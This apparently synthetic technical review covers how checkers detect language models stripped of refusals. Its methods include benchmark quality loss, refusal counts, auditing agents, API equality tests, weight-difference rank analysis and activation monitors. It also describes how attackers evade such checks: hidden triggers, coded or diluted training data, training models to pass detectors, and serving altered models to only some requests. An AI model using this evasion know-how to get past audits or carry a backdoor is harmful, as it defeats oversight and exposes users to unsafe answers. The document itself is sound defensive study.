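Some of these alarms are partly right, because fine-tuning on harmless data may have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless data and picked the most harmful results that stayed within their limit on lost quality. These averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

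### Choosing a threshold

A 5% significance level limits false alarms to 5% only among models that are no worse than the reference. A 4-bit copy really is worse, so the test correctly detects a loss, and the false alarm comes from mistaking that loss for a sign of tampering. Adding questions makes this mistake more common, because with enough questions a checker would find a significant drop in quality in almost every compressed model.

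The test could instead flag only drops in score above a certain size. The table applies three such thresholds to MMLU scores from Halloran's 12 altered models and the ten harmlessly fine-tuned Llama models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*.

| Flag if the relative loss exceeds | Jailbreak-tuned (of 6) | Edited (of 6) | Harmless (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
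| 2% | 6 | 3 | 8 |

None of the three thresholds works well. The strictest one flags most of the harmless models and still misses half of the edited ones. The models it misses are all chat models. The sample is small, and six of the harmless models have only about a billion weights, so they may forget more than larger ones would. But the three edited chat models lost less on this benchmark than nine of the ten harmless models did, so any threshold that catches those edits would also flag those nine.

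Each added benchmark increases the chance of a false alarm. If nine independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged model, at least one will do so 37% of the time. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Pooling all the questions into one score avoids this, but it can hide a loss that affects only one ability. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary test of seven traits in models trained on harmful advice, where two traits shifted but the overall score did not. Kübler and colleagues suggest also testing the benchmark with the most significant fall, correcting for having selected it. This extra test suits jailbreak-tuning, which mostly damages instruction following.

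### When few models are altered

The chance that a flagged model has lost its safety training depends on what share of the tested models have lost theirs. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a hosting site receives 10,000 models and 1 in 100 has been stripped of its refusals. The site's test catches 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
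|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not stripped | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged models, or about 4%, are stripped. The test catches about nine in ten stripped models, but there are so many unstripped models that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. At the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for nearly half of the flagged models to be stripped.

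The test's flags are much more reliable when there is already reason for suspicion. If half the models in a batch were stripped, the same test would be correct for 82% of the models it flagged. A company investigating a leak or an odd download can therefore learn more from a fall in quality than a site that screens every upload can.

The 90% catch rate is also optimistic. In the table of thresholds, a 10% limit wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless models, the same rate as in this example, but caught only 4 of the 12 altered ones. One automated tool produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If edits made up the same share of the site's stripped models, and its test caught 90% of the fine-tuned models but none of the edited ones, it would catch about 41 of the 100 stripped models. Only about 2% of the models it flagged would be stripped.

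### When the threshold is known

These catch rates apply when the people altering models ignore the test. Anyone who knows the limit can measure the quality loss and keep only the versions that stay within it. Hossain and colleagues selected attacks this way, with their limit of 10%.

A catch rate measured on careless alterations then no longer predicts how many future ones the test will catch. But the false alarm rate stays the same, since people who compress or fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons aren't trying to pass the test. In the example above, if the catch rate fell from 90% to 20%, the test would flag stripped and unstripped models equally often, so a flag would not help identify stripped models. If it fell further, a flagged model would be less likely to be stripped than an unflagged one.

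Keeping the benchmark questions secret stops people from tuning a model to them, but a model that has kept its general abilities will do well on them anyway. A stricter limit on quality loss would catch some of the models that now pass, but it would also flag more models that were merely compressed or harmlessly fine-tuned.

### What the test can still do

The test is still a good way to find careless changes. A tester doesn't need 3.4 million questions to notice that Llama's MMLU score has dropped by 10 points or that a faulty setup has cut a model's accuracy by more than two thirds. A company would want to know about either before deploying the model, whatever the cause.

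The test can also help a checker decide which models to examine first. In the illustration, a flagged model is more than four times as likely to be stripped as one picked at random, and a checker who inspected the flagged fifth more closely would find 90 of the 100 stripped models. A false alarm would create some extra work but wouldn't lead to an accusation.

Some precautions make such a ranking fairer. A checker who has the reference weights can compress them the same way the suspect's were compressed, so that compression doesn't explain any difference between the two models. Kaplan also recommends comparing the reference model with itself, to see how much difference noise alone produces, and then trying the test on models with changes of known strength.

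The checker can also reduce computing time by leaving out questions that rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions came out the same way every time. Removing those questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression.

Even a careful ranking by lost quality puts the most damaged models at the top. Halloran's edited chat models lost almost nothing on MMLU, so they would rank near the bottom, among unaltered models.

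## Testing refusals and comparing answers

A checker can easily identify the edited chat models that look intact on MMLU by asking them harmful questions. The checker sends the same harmful requests to the suspect and the reference model and compares how often each refuses. Fine-tuning and the weight edit are both meant to lower the suspect's refusal rate, so neither can succeed without changing it.

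### Counting refusals

Halloran ran StrongREJECT on the six original models and their 12 altered copies and graded the answers with a small language model trained for the benchmark.

| Refusal rate | Original | Jailbreak-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
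| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

All 12 altered copies refused less often than their originals. Jailbreak-tuning reduced refusals more than the weight edit in three of the six models, and the edit reduced them more in the other three. A refusal test therefore does not systematically miss edited models the way a quality test does.

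A few requests are enough to test the Llama chat model. Suppose a checker picks five at random and flags the model if it answers three or more. The original model answers only 1.6% of such requests, so the checker would wrongly flag it about once in 25,000 tests. The edited copy answers 90.1% and would be flagged more than 99% of the time.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B is much harder to judge, because the edit lowered its refusal rate by only 10.6 points. The earlier formula for an 80% chance of detection gives:

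n = 7.85 × (0.812 × 0.188 + 0.706 × 0.294) / 0.106² ≈ 250 requests for each model

That is most of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Testing the jailbreak-tuned reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B would take about 316 prompts, slightly more than the benchmark has. A request-by-request comparison would usually need fewer. The small drops are also less alarming because these models still handle most harmful requests as they did before.

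### Why the original has to take the same test

Messenger sent 20 requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests, to 14 models and recorded the share that each model answered. Partial answers seem to have counted as half.

| Compliance rate | As released | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.05 | 1.00 (edited) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.93 (edited), 0.97 (fine-tuned) |
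| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | none tested |

The edited Gemma model answered all 20 requests, while the original answered about one. But the unmodified Llama model complied with more than half, and the unmodified Mistral model with nearly all. Among the five models with their refusals removed, the lowest compliance rate was 82%, well below unmodified Mistral's, so no fixed limit on compliance could flag all five and still pass every unmodified model.

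A refusal test also has little to measure in a model like Mistral, because removing every remaining refusal would raise its compliance rate by only 0.05.

The reference score has to come from the same test as the suspect model's score. Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of requests in Halloran's test but complied with 57% in Messenger's. Messenger's test used twenty requests, and the resulting margin of error of about 22 points is far too small to explain the gap. The two tests also used different requests and graders. Messenger's program looked for refusal phrases only in the first 250 characters of each answer, although spot checks supported its results.

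### What a refusal test can miss

Failing a refusal test clearly shows that a model has changed, but a model that passes may refuse only the requests in the test. If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen requests, the checker can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1% of requests from the same source. That figure does not apply to requests on other subjects or in another form.

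Fine-tuning can teach a model to comply only when a request contains a particular trigger. A checker who does not know the trigger will see ordinary refusals, no matter how many requests the test contains. Messenger points out that someone can also train a model to refuse the requests in the published collections while it answers new ones. Testing with private requests helps with that second problem but does not reveal a trigger.

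A search for refusal phrases can also miscount empty answers as compliance and helpful answers with a disclaimer as refusals. Grading the whole answer reduces both errors but takes more work.

Even a real drop in refusals does not show that anyone intended it, since Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca that fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause one. A company would still want to know about the drop before deciding whether to deploy the model, but a hosting site would need other evidence to decide whether the uploader had acted in bad faith.

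### Whether an altered model still recognizes harm

An altered model may answer a harmful request even though it can still classify the request as harmful. To test this, Kabir and Tiganj had their models rate each harmful request, without answering it, on how badly it violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They read each rating from the probabilities the model gave to a few one-token labels, so a model could not fail just because it formatted its answer badly.

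The RLVR models gave nearly the same ratings as the originals, although they would answer the same requests if asked directly. The supervised models' ratings fell sharply. The edited Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, while the edited Qwen's were between those of the original and the supervised version.

With this "self-audit", the checker never has to generate or store harmful answers. But a checker who used nothing else would pass both RLVR models and the edited Llama. A low rating is a reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning, but a normal rating shows very little about what the model will do.

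In a second experiment, the researchers added a short reminder to each harmful request, instructing the model to consider before answering whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table gives average scores for harmful compliance, with a maximum of 5. The unmodified Qwen model scored 1.04 without the reminder.

| Version | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
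|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RLVR | 4.99 | 1.53 |
| Llama, RLVR | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, supervised | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Llama, supervised | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The reminder restored most of the original model's behaviour in the RLVR version of Qwen. It lowered compliance moderately in the edited Qwen and more in the edited Llama. Kabir and Tiganj think that supervised training destroys a model's awareness of safety violations but that RLVR leaves it intact, so a reminder can reactivate it.

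The supervised models had also become much worse at following instructions in general, so they may have ignored the reminder. The collapse in the self-audit ratings supports Kabir and Tiganj's view, but both explanations could be partly right.

A company checking a model needs to test it with the company's own safety instructions, to see what its users will get, and without them, to see what the model does by itself. If it tested the RLVR version of Qwen only with those instructions, it could see the model refuse most harmful requests and conclude that its safety training was intact. Anyone who later ran the model without the instructions would find that it complied with nearly all such requests.

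### Checks at a fine-tuning service

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three kinds of check that companies selling fine-tuning already run: filters on the training data, evaluations of the finished model, and moderation of requests and answers once the model is in use. For the second kind, it cites the safety checks in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide and a safety evaluation that Microsoft was offering as a preview in July 2025.

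The researchers ran eight published attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its checks. They also ran the attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In two datasets, it flagged only examples from HelpSteer, a harmless collection the researchers had used as filler. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's examples, including a passage about the nature of death. In the dataset that hid 1% harmful examples among HelpSteer's, it flagged none of the harmful ones.

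A filter that checks one example at a time cannot catch these attacks reliably, because most of the examples look harmless on their own. Some attacks teach the model to communicate in code, and others make it comply only when a certain phrase or system prompt is present. The resulting model can then also pass an ordinary refusal test.

### How an auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues gave the job to an auditing agent, a language model that uses software tools and chooses what to examine next. They used Claude Sonnet 4 without training it for this purpose. The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, query the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and run short programs. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or rewritten to match what it had found in the training data.

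The benchmark with rewritten requests gives the agent an advantage over a fixed refusal test. If the training examples all use the same code, for instance, the agent can learn the code from them and use it to write a harmful request. The original model can't interpret the request, but the fine-tuned model answers it, and the agent decodes the answer. The agent then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the service blocks or reviews any job that scores above its chosen limit.

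The researchers had the agent audit each of the eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models 20 separate times. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at two false alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The fixed benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
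| Data, questions and the fixed benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and the rewritten benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with summaries and programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The fixed benchmark alone caught about a fifth of the attacks, which roughly indicates how well an ordinary refusal test detects hidden behaviour. With the full set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% and flagged every attack at least once in its 20 audits.

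The agent did worst on an attack whose training data consisted only of number sequences written by another misaligned model. It also had more trouble with a code hidden in poetry than with one that substituted letters. Attacks that hid a few harmful examples in a large dataset mostly went undetected until the agent could get a summary of all the data.

More tools did not always help. When no false alarms were allowed, the agent caught 6.2% of the attacks with the full set of tools and 45.3% with only the training data, questions and rewritten benchmark. An agent with more ways to probe a model also finds more faults in harmless models. A model trained on instructions in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither helpful nor coherent. The agent also gave high risk scores to a model trained on protein data because it flagged the data as containing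 false medical information.

The 1% false-alarm rate reflects roughly one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five harmless models. Customers upload a much wider range of data, so the true rate could easily be higher. If the 1% rate held in the earlier illustration of 10,000 jobs, the agent would flag about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 36% of its flags would be correct, compared with 4% for the quality-loss test.

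A service can afford to repeat the audit, since one audit with access to the data and both models cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Egler and colleagues still consider the method unready for production because attackers could often get past it. They tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

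### Checking which model an API serves

Users of an API can compare its answers with those of the model the provider claims to serve. Researchers developed these comparisons mainly to catch providers that quietly substitute a cheaper or compressed model. They can also reveal that someone has fine-tuned the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several answers to each prompt from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They then counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as much as it resembles another API answer. The test measures the difference as:

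distance = average match within the API's answers + average match within the reference answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but an API answer and a reference answer match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17, or 6. The checker can repeatedly shuffle answers between the API and reference sets and recalculate the distance to see how often chance alone produces one at least that large.

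With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. A watermarked model is adjusted to use certain words more often so that software can recognize its text. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B very gently on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it by having it continue Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning on one subject had changed the model's answers on an unrelated one, so a checker may be able to detect training on harmful material with harmless prompts.

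*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only one API answer per prompt, which makes it look more like normal traffic. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local reference copy of the model, then ranks these and the API's answer by how unexpected their words are given the copy's predictions. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the API's ranks should then be spread evenly, and a cluster at one end shows that the models differ.

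The researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model with adapters on 500 examples of harmful or harmless material. The test detected changes within the first pass through the data. It was poor at detecting 8-bit compression, flagging one compressed Gemma model about as often as it would flag an unchanged one.

### Reading token probabilities

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the tokens the model considered, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat the request ten times and average the results, because the numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed. If one token's average log probability moves from −0.50 to −0.60, for example, its probability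 has fallen from about 61% to 55%. The test averages the size of these differences over all the tokens recorded.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models to compare three methods. They report the results as AUC, roughly the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

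| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Matching answers, after Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

Token probabilities revealed changes as small as a single step of full fine-tuning. Adapters were harder to detect because they changed the weights far less. In the smallest model, 256 steps with an adapter moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. These changes were deliberately small, though, and adapters that remove most of a model's refusals would probably be easier to detect.

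The altered versions did not include the weight edit. Still, all eight edits that Young measured shifted first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Chauvin and colleagues' method checks those probabilities, so it would probably detect many edited models whose benchmark scores had not changed.

Most users can't apply this method because only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore develops a test that needs only the text of the answers, and tries it on fine-tuned models and live APIs.

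### Why a detected change is not proof of safety removal

All these tests check whether two models give the same distribution of answers, and safety removal is only one of many reasons the distributions might differ. Zhu, Ye and colleagues detected fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data as well as on harmful answers. Their test also detected a hidden jailbreak prompt that the provider had added to every request, which doesn't change the weights. When they tried Gao and colleagues' method on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it flagged the model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

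Real services change often. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. In one case the probabilities stayed the same, so the change seems to have been in how the software turned tokens into text. Two of the providers they contacted declined to share details and two did not reply, so the causes of most changes remain unknown. Chauvin and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

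A comparison over time also misses any change made before monitoring began. If the provider was already serving an altered model, its answers will stay consistent. Comparing against a trusted local copy avoids this problem, but no such copy exists for a closed model like GPT-4.1.

A provider can also serve the original model to some users and an altered one to others, or choose between them based on the request. Zhu, Ye and colleagues studied mixtures in which the altered model handled a random share of requests, and their test grew weaker as that share fell. A checker who sends only harmless prompts would find nothing if the altered model received only harmful ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies random mixtures and several other ways a provider might evade such tests. It suggests that secure hardware could eventually prove which model ran, if providers agreed to use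 it.

Later work also looks for evidence beyond the answers. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed used to pick each token, so the reference copy should produce almost exactly the same answer, and a provider has much less room to substitute a different one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove that it carried out the claimed computation. It keeps overhead low by assuming that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a substantial share of requests. That assumption suits a provider trying to save money, but an altered model could do serious harm with only a few answers.

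In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor with secret verification material examines the reasoning summaries that users can already see. All three approaches check whether the provider is running the model it claims to run. If that model had lost its safety training before the provider received it, an honest provider would still pass, and only a test of the model's behaviour or an inspection of its weights or activations could reveal the problem.

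## Looking for the change in the weights

A behavioural test detects only the changes that its requests bring out, so it can miss a model that complies with harmful requests only after a secret trigger. The weights contain the whole change, and someone with the files can examine them without sending any requests. How much they can learn depends mainly on whether they also have a trustworthy copy of the original model.

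### Hashes and signatures

The easiest check is to compare the cryptographic hashes of the two files. Changing one weight out of 8 billion produces a completely different hash, so if the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match, because harmless compression or conversion changes the hash as completely as removing safety training does. A host that rejected every mismatch would also reject every compressed copy.

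The checker also needs a hash that comes from the real publisher. If the hash is on the same page as the file, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The publisher computes it from the hash and a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the model refuses anything, since someone who alters a model can sign the result with their own key.

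A compressed copy can never match the publisher's signature, but the checker still needs signatures to confirm that the original it compares the copy with is genuine. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested what happens when the reference is wrong. One test imitated an honest mistake by comparing an edited chat model with the base model instead of the chat model it came from. The main weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to flag the edited model. But when the supposed original was itself an edited model, the audit missed both models it was tried on. Hurtado argues that a host should accept only a reference with a publisher-signed hash or similar proof of origin, and never one that the uploader supplies.

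Some files have no reliable label. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a pattern in the weights that links fine-tuned, pruned and compressed copies to the model they came from, and reports that it perfectly separated these copies from independently trained models. This could help identify the base model for the hundreds of repositories where 10a Labs could not establish it. The pattern also survived when the researchers reordered or rescaled a model's internal units, which barely affects the model's answers but can ruin a number-by-number comparison of weights.

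### Subtracting the original

With both files in hand, the checker can subtract each original matrix W from the suspect's matrix W′. For a complete weight edit along the refusal direction r, the result is:

W′ − W = −r rᵀW

This difference has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, r. The edit uses the same r for every matrix it changes, in every layer.

A small example uses r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and two matrices from different layers, each with two columns.

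| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, original | (3, 4, 1) | (1, −0.5, 2) |
| Matrix 1, edited | (0, 0, 1) | (0.88, −0.66, 2) |
| Difference | (−3, −4, 0) | (−0.12, −0.16, 0) |
| Matrix 2, original | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 1) |
| Matrix 2, edited | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (−2.4, 1.8, 1) |
| Difference | (−1.2, −1.6, 0) | (−2.4, −3.2, 0) |

The edited matrices look unremarkable, but in all four columns of the differences, the second number is 4/3 of the first and the third is zero. Someone who didn't already know r could work it out from these columns, except for its sign.

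An adapter leaves a different pattern in the weights. If its matrix B has ten columns, the difference BA can have rank up to ten. Training also fits a separate B to each weight matrix, so the changes need not share a direction. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank.

A low rank still doesn't prove that someone edited the weights. People sometimes train rank-one adapters, and *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that training a matrix repeatedly on a single input also changes it by a rank-one amount. The checker can look for a more specific sign, because the edit subtracts exactly what the original matrix wrote along r, and nothing in ordinary training would produce that match. In matrix 2, the original columns have components of 2 and 4 along r, and the differences are −2r and −4r.

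### Is it the refusal direction?

To find out what the shared direction does, the checker can compare it with the refusal direction, computed from the reference model's activations. If u is the shared direction found in the weights and r is the refusal direction, both with length 1, then |uᵀr| measures how closely they align. For two random directions in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, this value is typically about 0.016, so even 0.5 would be far too high to be chance.

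A real refusal edit may still score well below 1, because r varies with the layer and the requests used to compute it. The model's design matters too. Messenger notes that two public models labelled "abliterated" were made with different methods. One is a Gemma-2 model, in which each layer normalizes its output before adding it to the residual stream. Its maker found that editing the weights did not have the same effect as removing the direction from the activations.

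Hurtado also describes a score that measures how much of a given direction has gone. For a direction v:

removal = 1 − (vᵀW′ · vᵀW) / ‖vᵀW‖²

Here vᵀW lists how much each column of the original matrix writes along v. The score is 0 if the edit left those amounts unchanged, 0.5 if it halved them, and 1 if it removed them. Both matrices in the example score 1 for r and 0 for the direction (0, 0, 1), which the edit did not change. A detector based on the highest of these scores reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on model families that Hurtado had not used to set its threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered models caught and the share of harmless models passed.

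Even clear evidence that a model was edited does not establish how it behaves now. Hurtado trained an edited model to refuse again, and it then refused every request in the test, while a copy without this training refused 12%. The retrained model's weight difference was still as close to rank one as before. A checker who finds the refusal direction missing should run a refusal test before concluding that the model is unsafe.

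### Results on public models

Differences between real models are rarely exactly rank one, so a checker needs a measure of how close they come. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, each with a singular value σ that gives its size. Hurtado uses the share of the total squared size that belongs to the largest piece:

rank-one share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

A complete edit along one direction gives 1, and a change made up of ten equal pieces gives 0.1.

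Hurtado averaged this share over the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle third of each model's layers. The test set had 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmless ones, mostly instruction fine-tunes and merges. With a threshold of 0.5, the measure caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. It did better when combined with a measure based on activations, catching 90% and wrongly flagging 11% on model families not used to set the threshold.

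That is far better than the quality-loss test's result on Halloran's models, though the two tests were run on different models. It is still not accurate enough to screen every upload. If 100 of 10,000 models were stripped of refusals, as in the earlier illustration, the combination would flag 90 of them and 1,089 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Hurtado recommends using it to choose which models a person should review.

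The 37 harmless models included no compressed copies. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, and these rounding errors scatter over thousands of directions. In a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest piece holds only about 4/4,096 of the total, or 0.1%. If the rounding errors in an edited model were as large as the edit, the rank-one share would fall to about 0.5, which might be below the threshold but is still about 500 times what rounding alone should produce. Compressing the reference in the same way, or checking whether the largest pieces of different matrices point in the same direction, should therefore recover much of the signal. These estimates are for ideal random errors, and real compression errors may be less evenly spread.

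*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes newer methods that fit a separate low-rank change to each matrix, so a checker can't rely on finding a shared vector. Hurtado could still use the rank-one share to detect models from a tool that removes refusal along several directions. But someone with full control of a model can train it to pass. Hurtado did this with one small model, which passed both measures and still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test requests.

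Some model designs give the checker more evidence of an edit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. When Yamaguchi and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20B, they changed each expert's matrix separately but used the same direction for all of them. Such an edit repeats its signature many times within a single layer.

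### A check that needs no original

The algebra of the edit also suggests a check for cases where no original is available. If someone has completely removed one r from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then rᵀW′ = 0 for each of them. The checker multiplies every such matrix by its own transpose and adds the results:

S = W′₁W′₁ᵀ + W′₂W′₂ᵀ + W′₃W′₃ᵀ + …

For any unit vector v, vᵀSv is the sum of the squared amounts that all the columns write along v. It is never negative, and in a fully edited model it is zero for r. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the minimum of vᵀSv over all unit vectors, so in that model it is zero. Its eigenvector is r, provided no other direction also gives zero.

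For the two original matrices in the example, the smallest eigenvalue of S is about 3.5. After the edit, the eigenvalues are 0, 5.9 and 11.3. Reordering or rescaling a layer's internal units can ruin a comparison by subtraction, but it would not remove the zero eigenvalue, because it affects only the input side of W′.

The algebra guarantees this, but the check's usefulness depends on how small the lowest eigenvalue normally is in unedited models. There seems to be no published test of the pooled sum S. The closest test is in *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). There, a check for a near-zero singular value in single matrices wrongly flagged 17 of 21 harmless public models, while a score that also used the original model separated all 21 from 23 edited ones.

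Those false alarms don't rule out the pooled version. A large square matrix usually has some direction along which it writes almost nothing, even if nobody has edited it. That direction should differ from matrix to matrix, so the sum of dozens of unedited matrices ought to have no such weak direction. An edit weakens the same direction in every matrix, so that direction stays weak in the sum.

A zero eigenvalue can also have a harmless cause. In some transformers, each layer subtracts the average of the residual stream's numbers before reading them. Software can subtract each column's average from that column of the writing matrices without changing the model's answers, which removes from the matrices' output the direction in which all the numbers are equal. A checker who finds a zero eigenvalue should therefore look at its eigenvector before drawing a conclusion.

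The signal weakens in several situations:

- **Partial edits.** Any matrix that the edit skipped still writes along r, and so does a matrix from which it removed only part of the component. The smallest eigenvalue is then above zero, though it may still be unusually low.
- **Several directions.** Removing three directions from every matrix gives three zeros, but removing a different direction from each layer may give none.
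- **Rounding.** Storing the edited weights in 16 bits should leave a few millionths of the normal squared amount along r. A typical 4-bit format might leave about 1%, which would be harder to tell from natural variation.
- **Later training.** Further fine-tuning can make the matrices write along r again.

A clear zero would thus be good evidence that someone had removed a direction, but not finding one would be little evidence that the refusals were intact. The check can't detect ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't force any direction to zero.

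### Watching for the changed directions in use

Fine-tuned models with a hidden trigger need a different approach. Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to find which inputs activate whatever the training added. For two matrices in each layer, they take the 20 largest components of the difference and keep the direction in which each component writes to the residual stream, which gives 40 directions per layer.

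As the fine-tuned model reads and writes text, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later input produces a value outside a direction's range, the monitor flags the input and widens that range. It needs no examples of the trigger or of the harmful training data.

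The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary text. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, the chance that the next ordinary input sets a new minimum or maximum is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about:

2t / n

For a model with 32 layers and 1,280 directions, 50,000 inputs would lower this limit to about 5%. The measured rates were under 1%, probably in part because an unusual input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

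Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. By the end of the answer, the monitor had flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations for eight of them, but only 66.7% for the ninth. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with much rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the main reason.

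They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain topics, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology. The monitor flagged 36.2% to 95.4% of conversations about those topics. It seems to work best when training has added a distinctive new reaction, and a reaction to a trigger is an extreme example.

None of the test models had undergone a refusal edit, and the monitor would probably miss a complete one. It would correctly find r from the largest piece of the weight difference. But the edited model can no longer write along r, so its activations would have zero similarity to r on every input, harmful or harmless, and would stay within the normal range. The checker has to compare the weight files to detect a weight edit.

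The method needs the base model's weights as well as the fine-tuned model's. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. They also acknowledge that someone who knows about the method could evade it by rearranging the model's internal dimensions, although this would make the difference from the base model suspiciously large.

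The same directions can suggest to an auditor what training changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another language model describe the conversations that activated each direction most and least. About 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B mentioned refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B had an unusual number of directions related to emoji, and in tests it used emoji more often than the other two models. A search like this can't find a backdoor unless its trigger occurs in the conversations.

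### Frontier models that read raw weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, could work out what small networks did by looking at their raw weights. A team at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days trying to reproduce and extend this work. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of whether Astra could find a tampered language model without running it.

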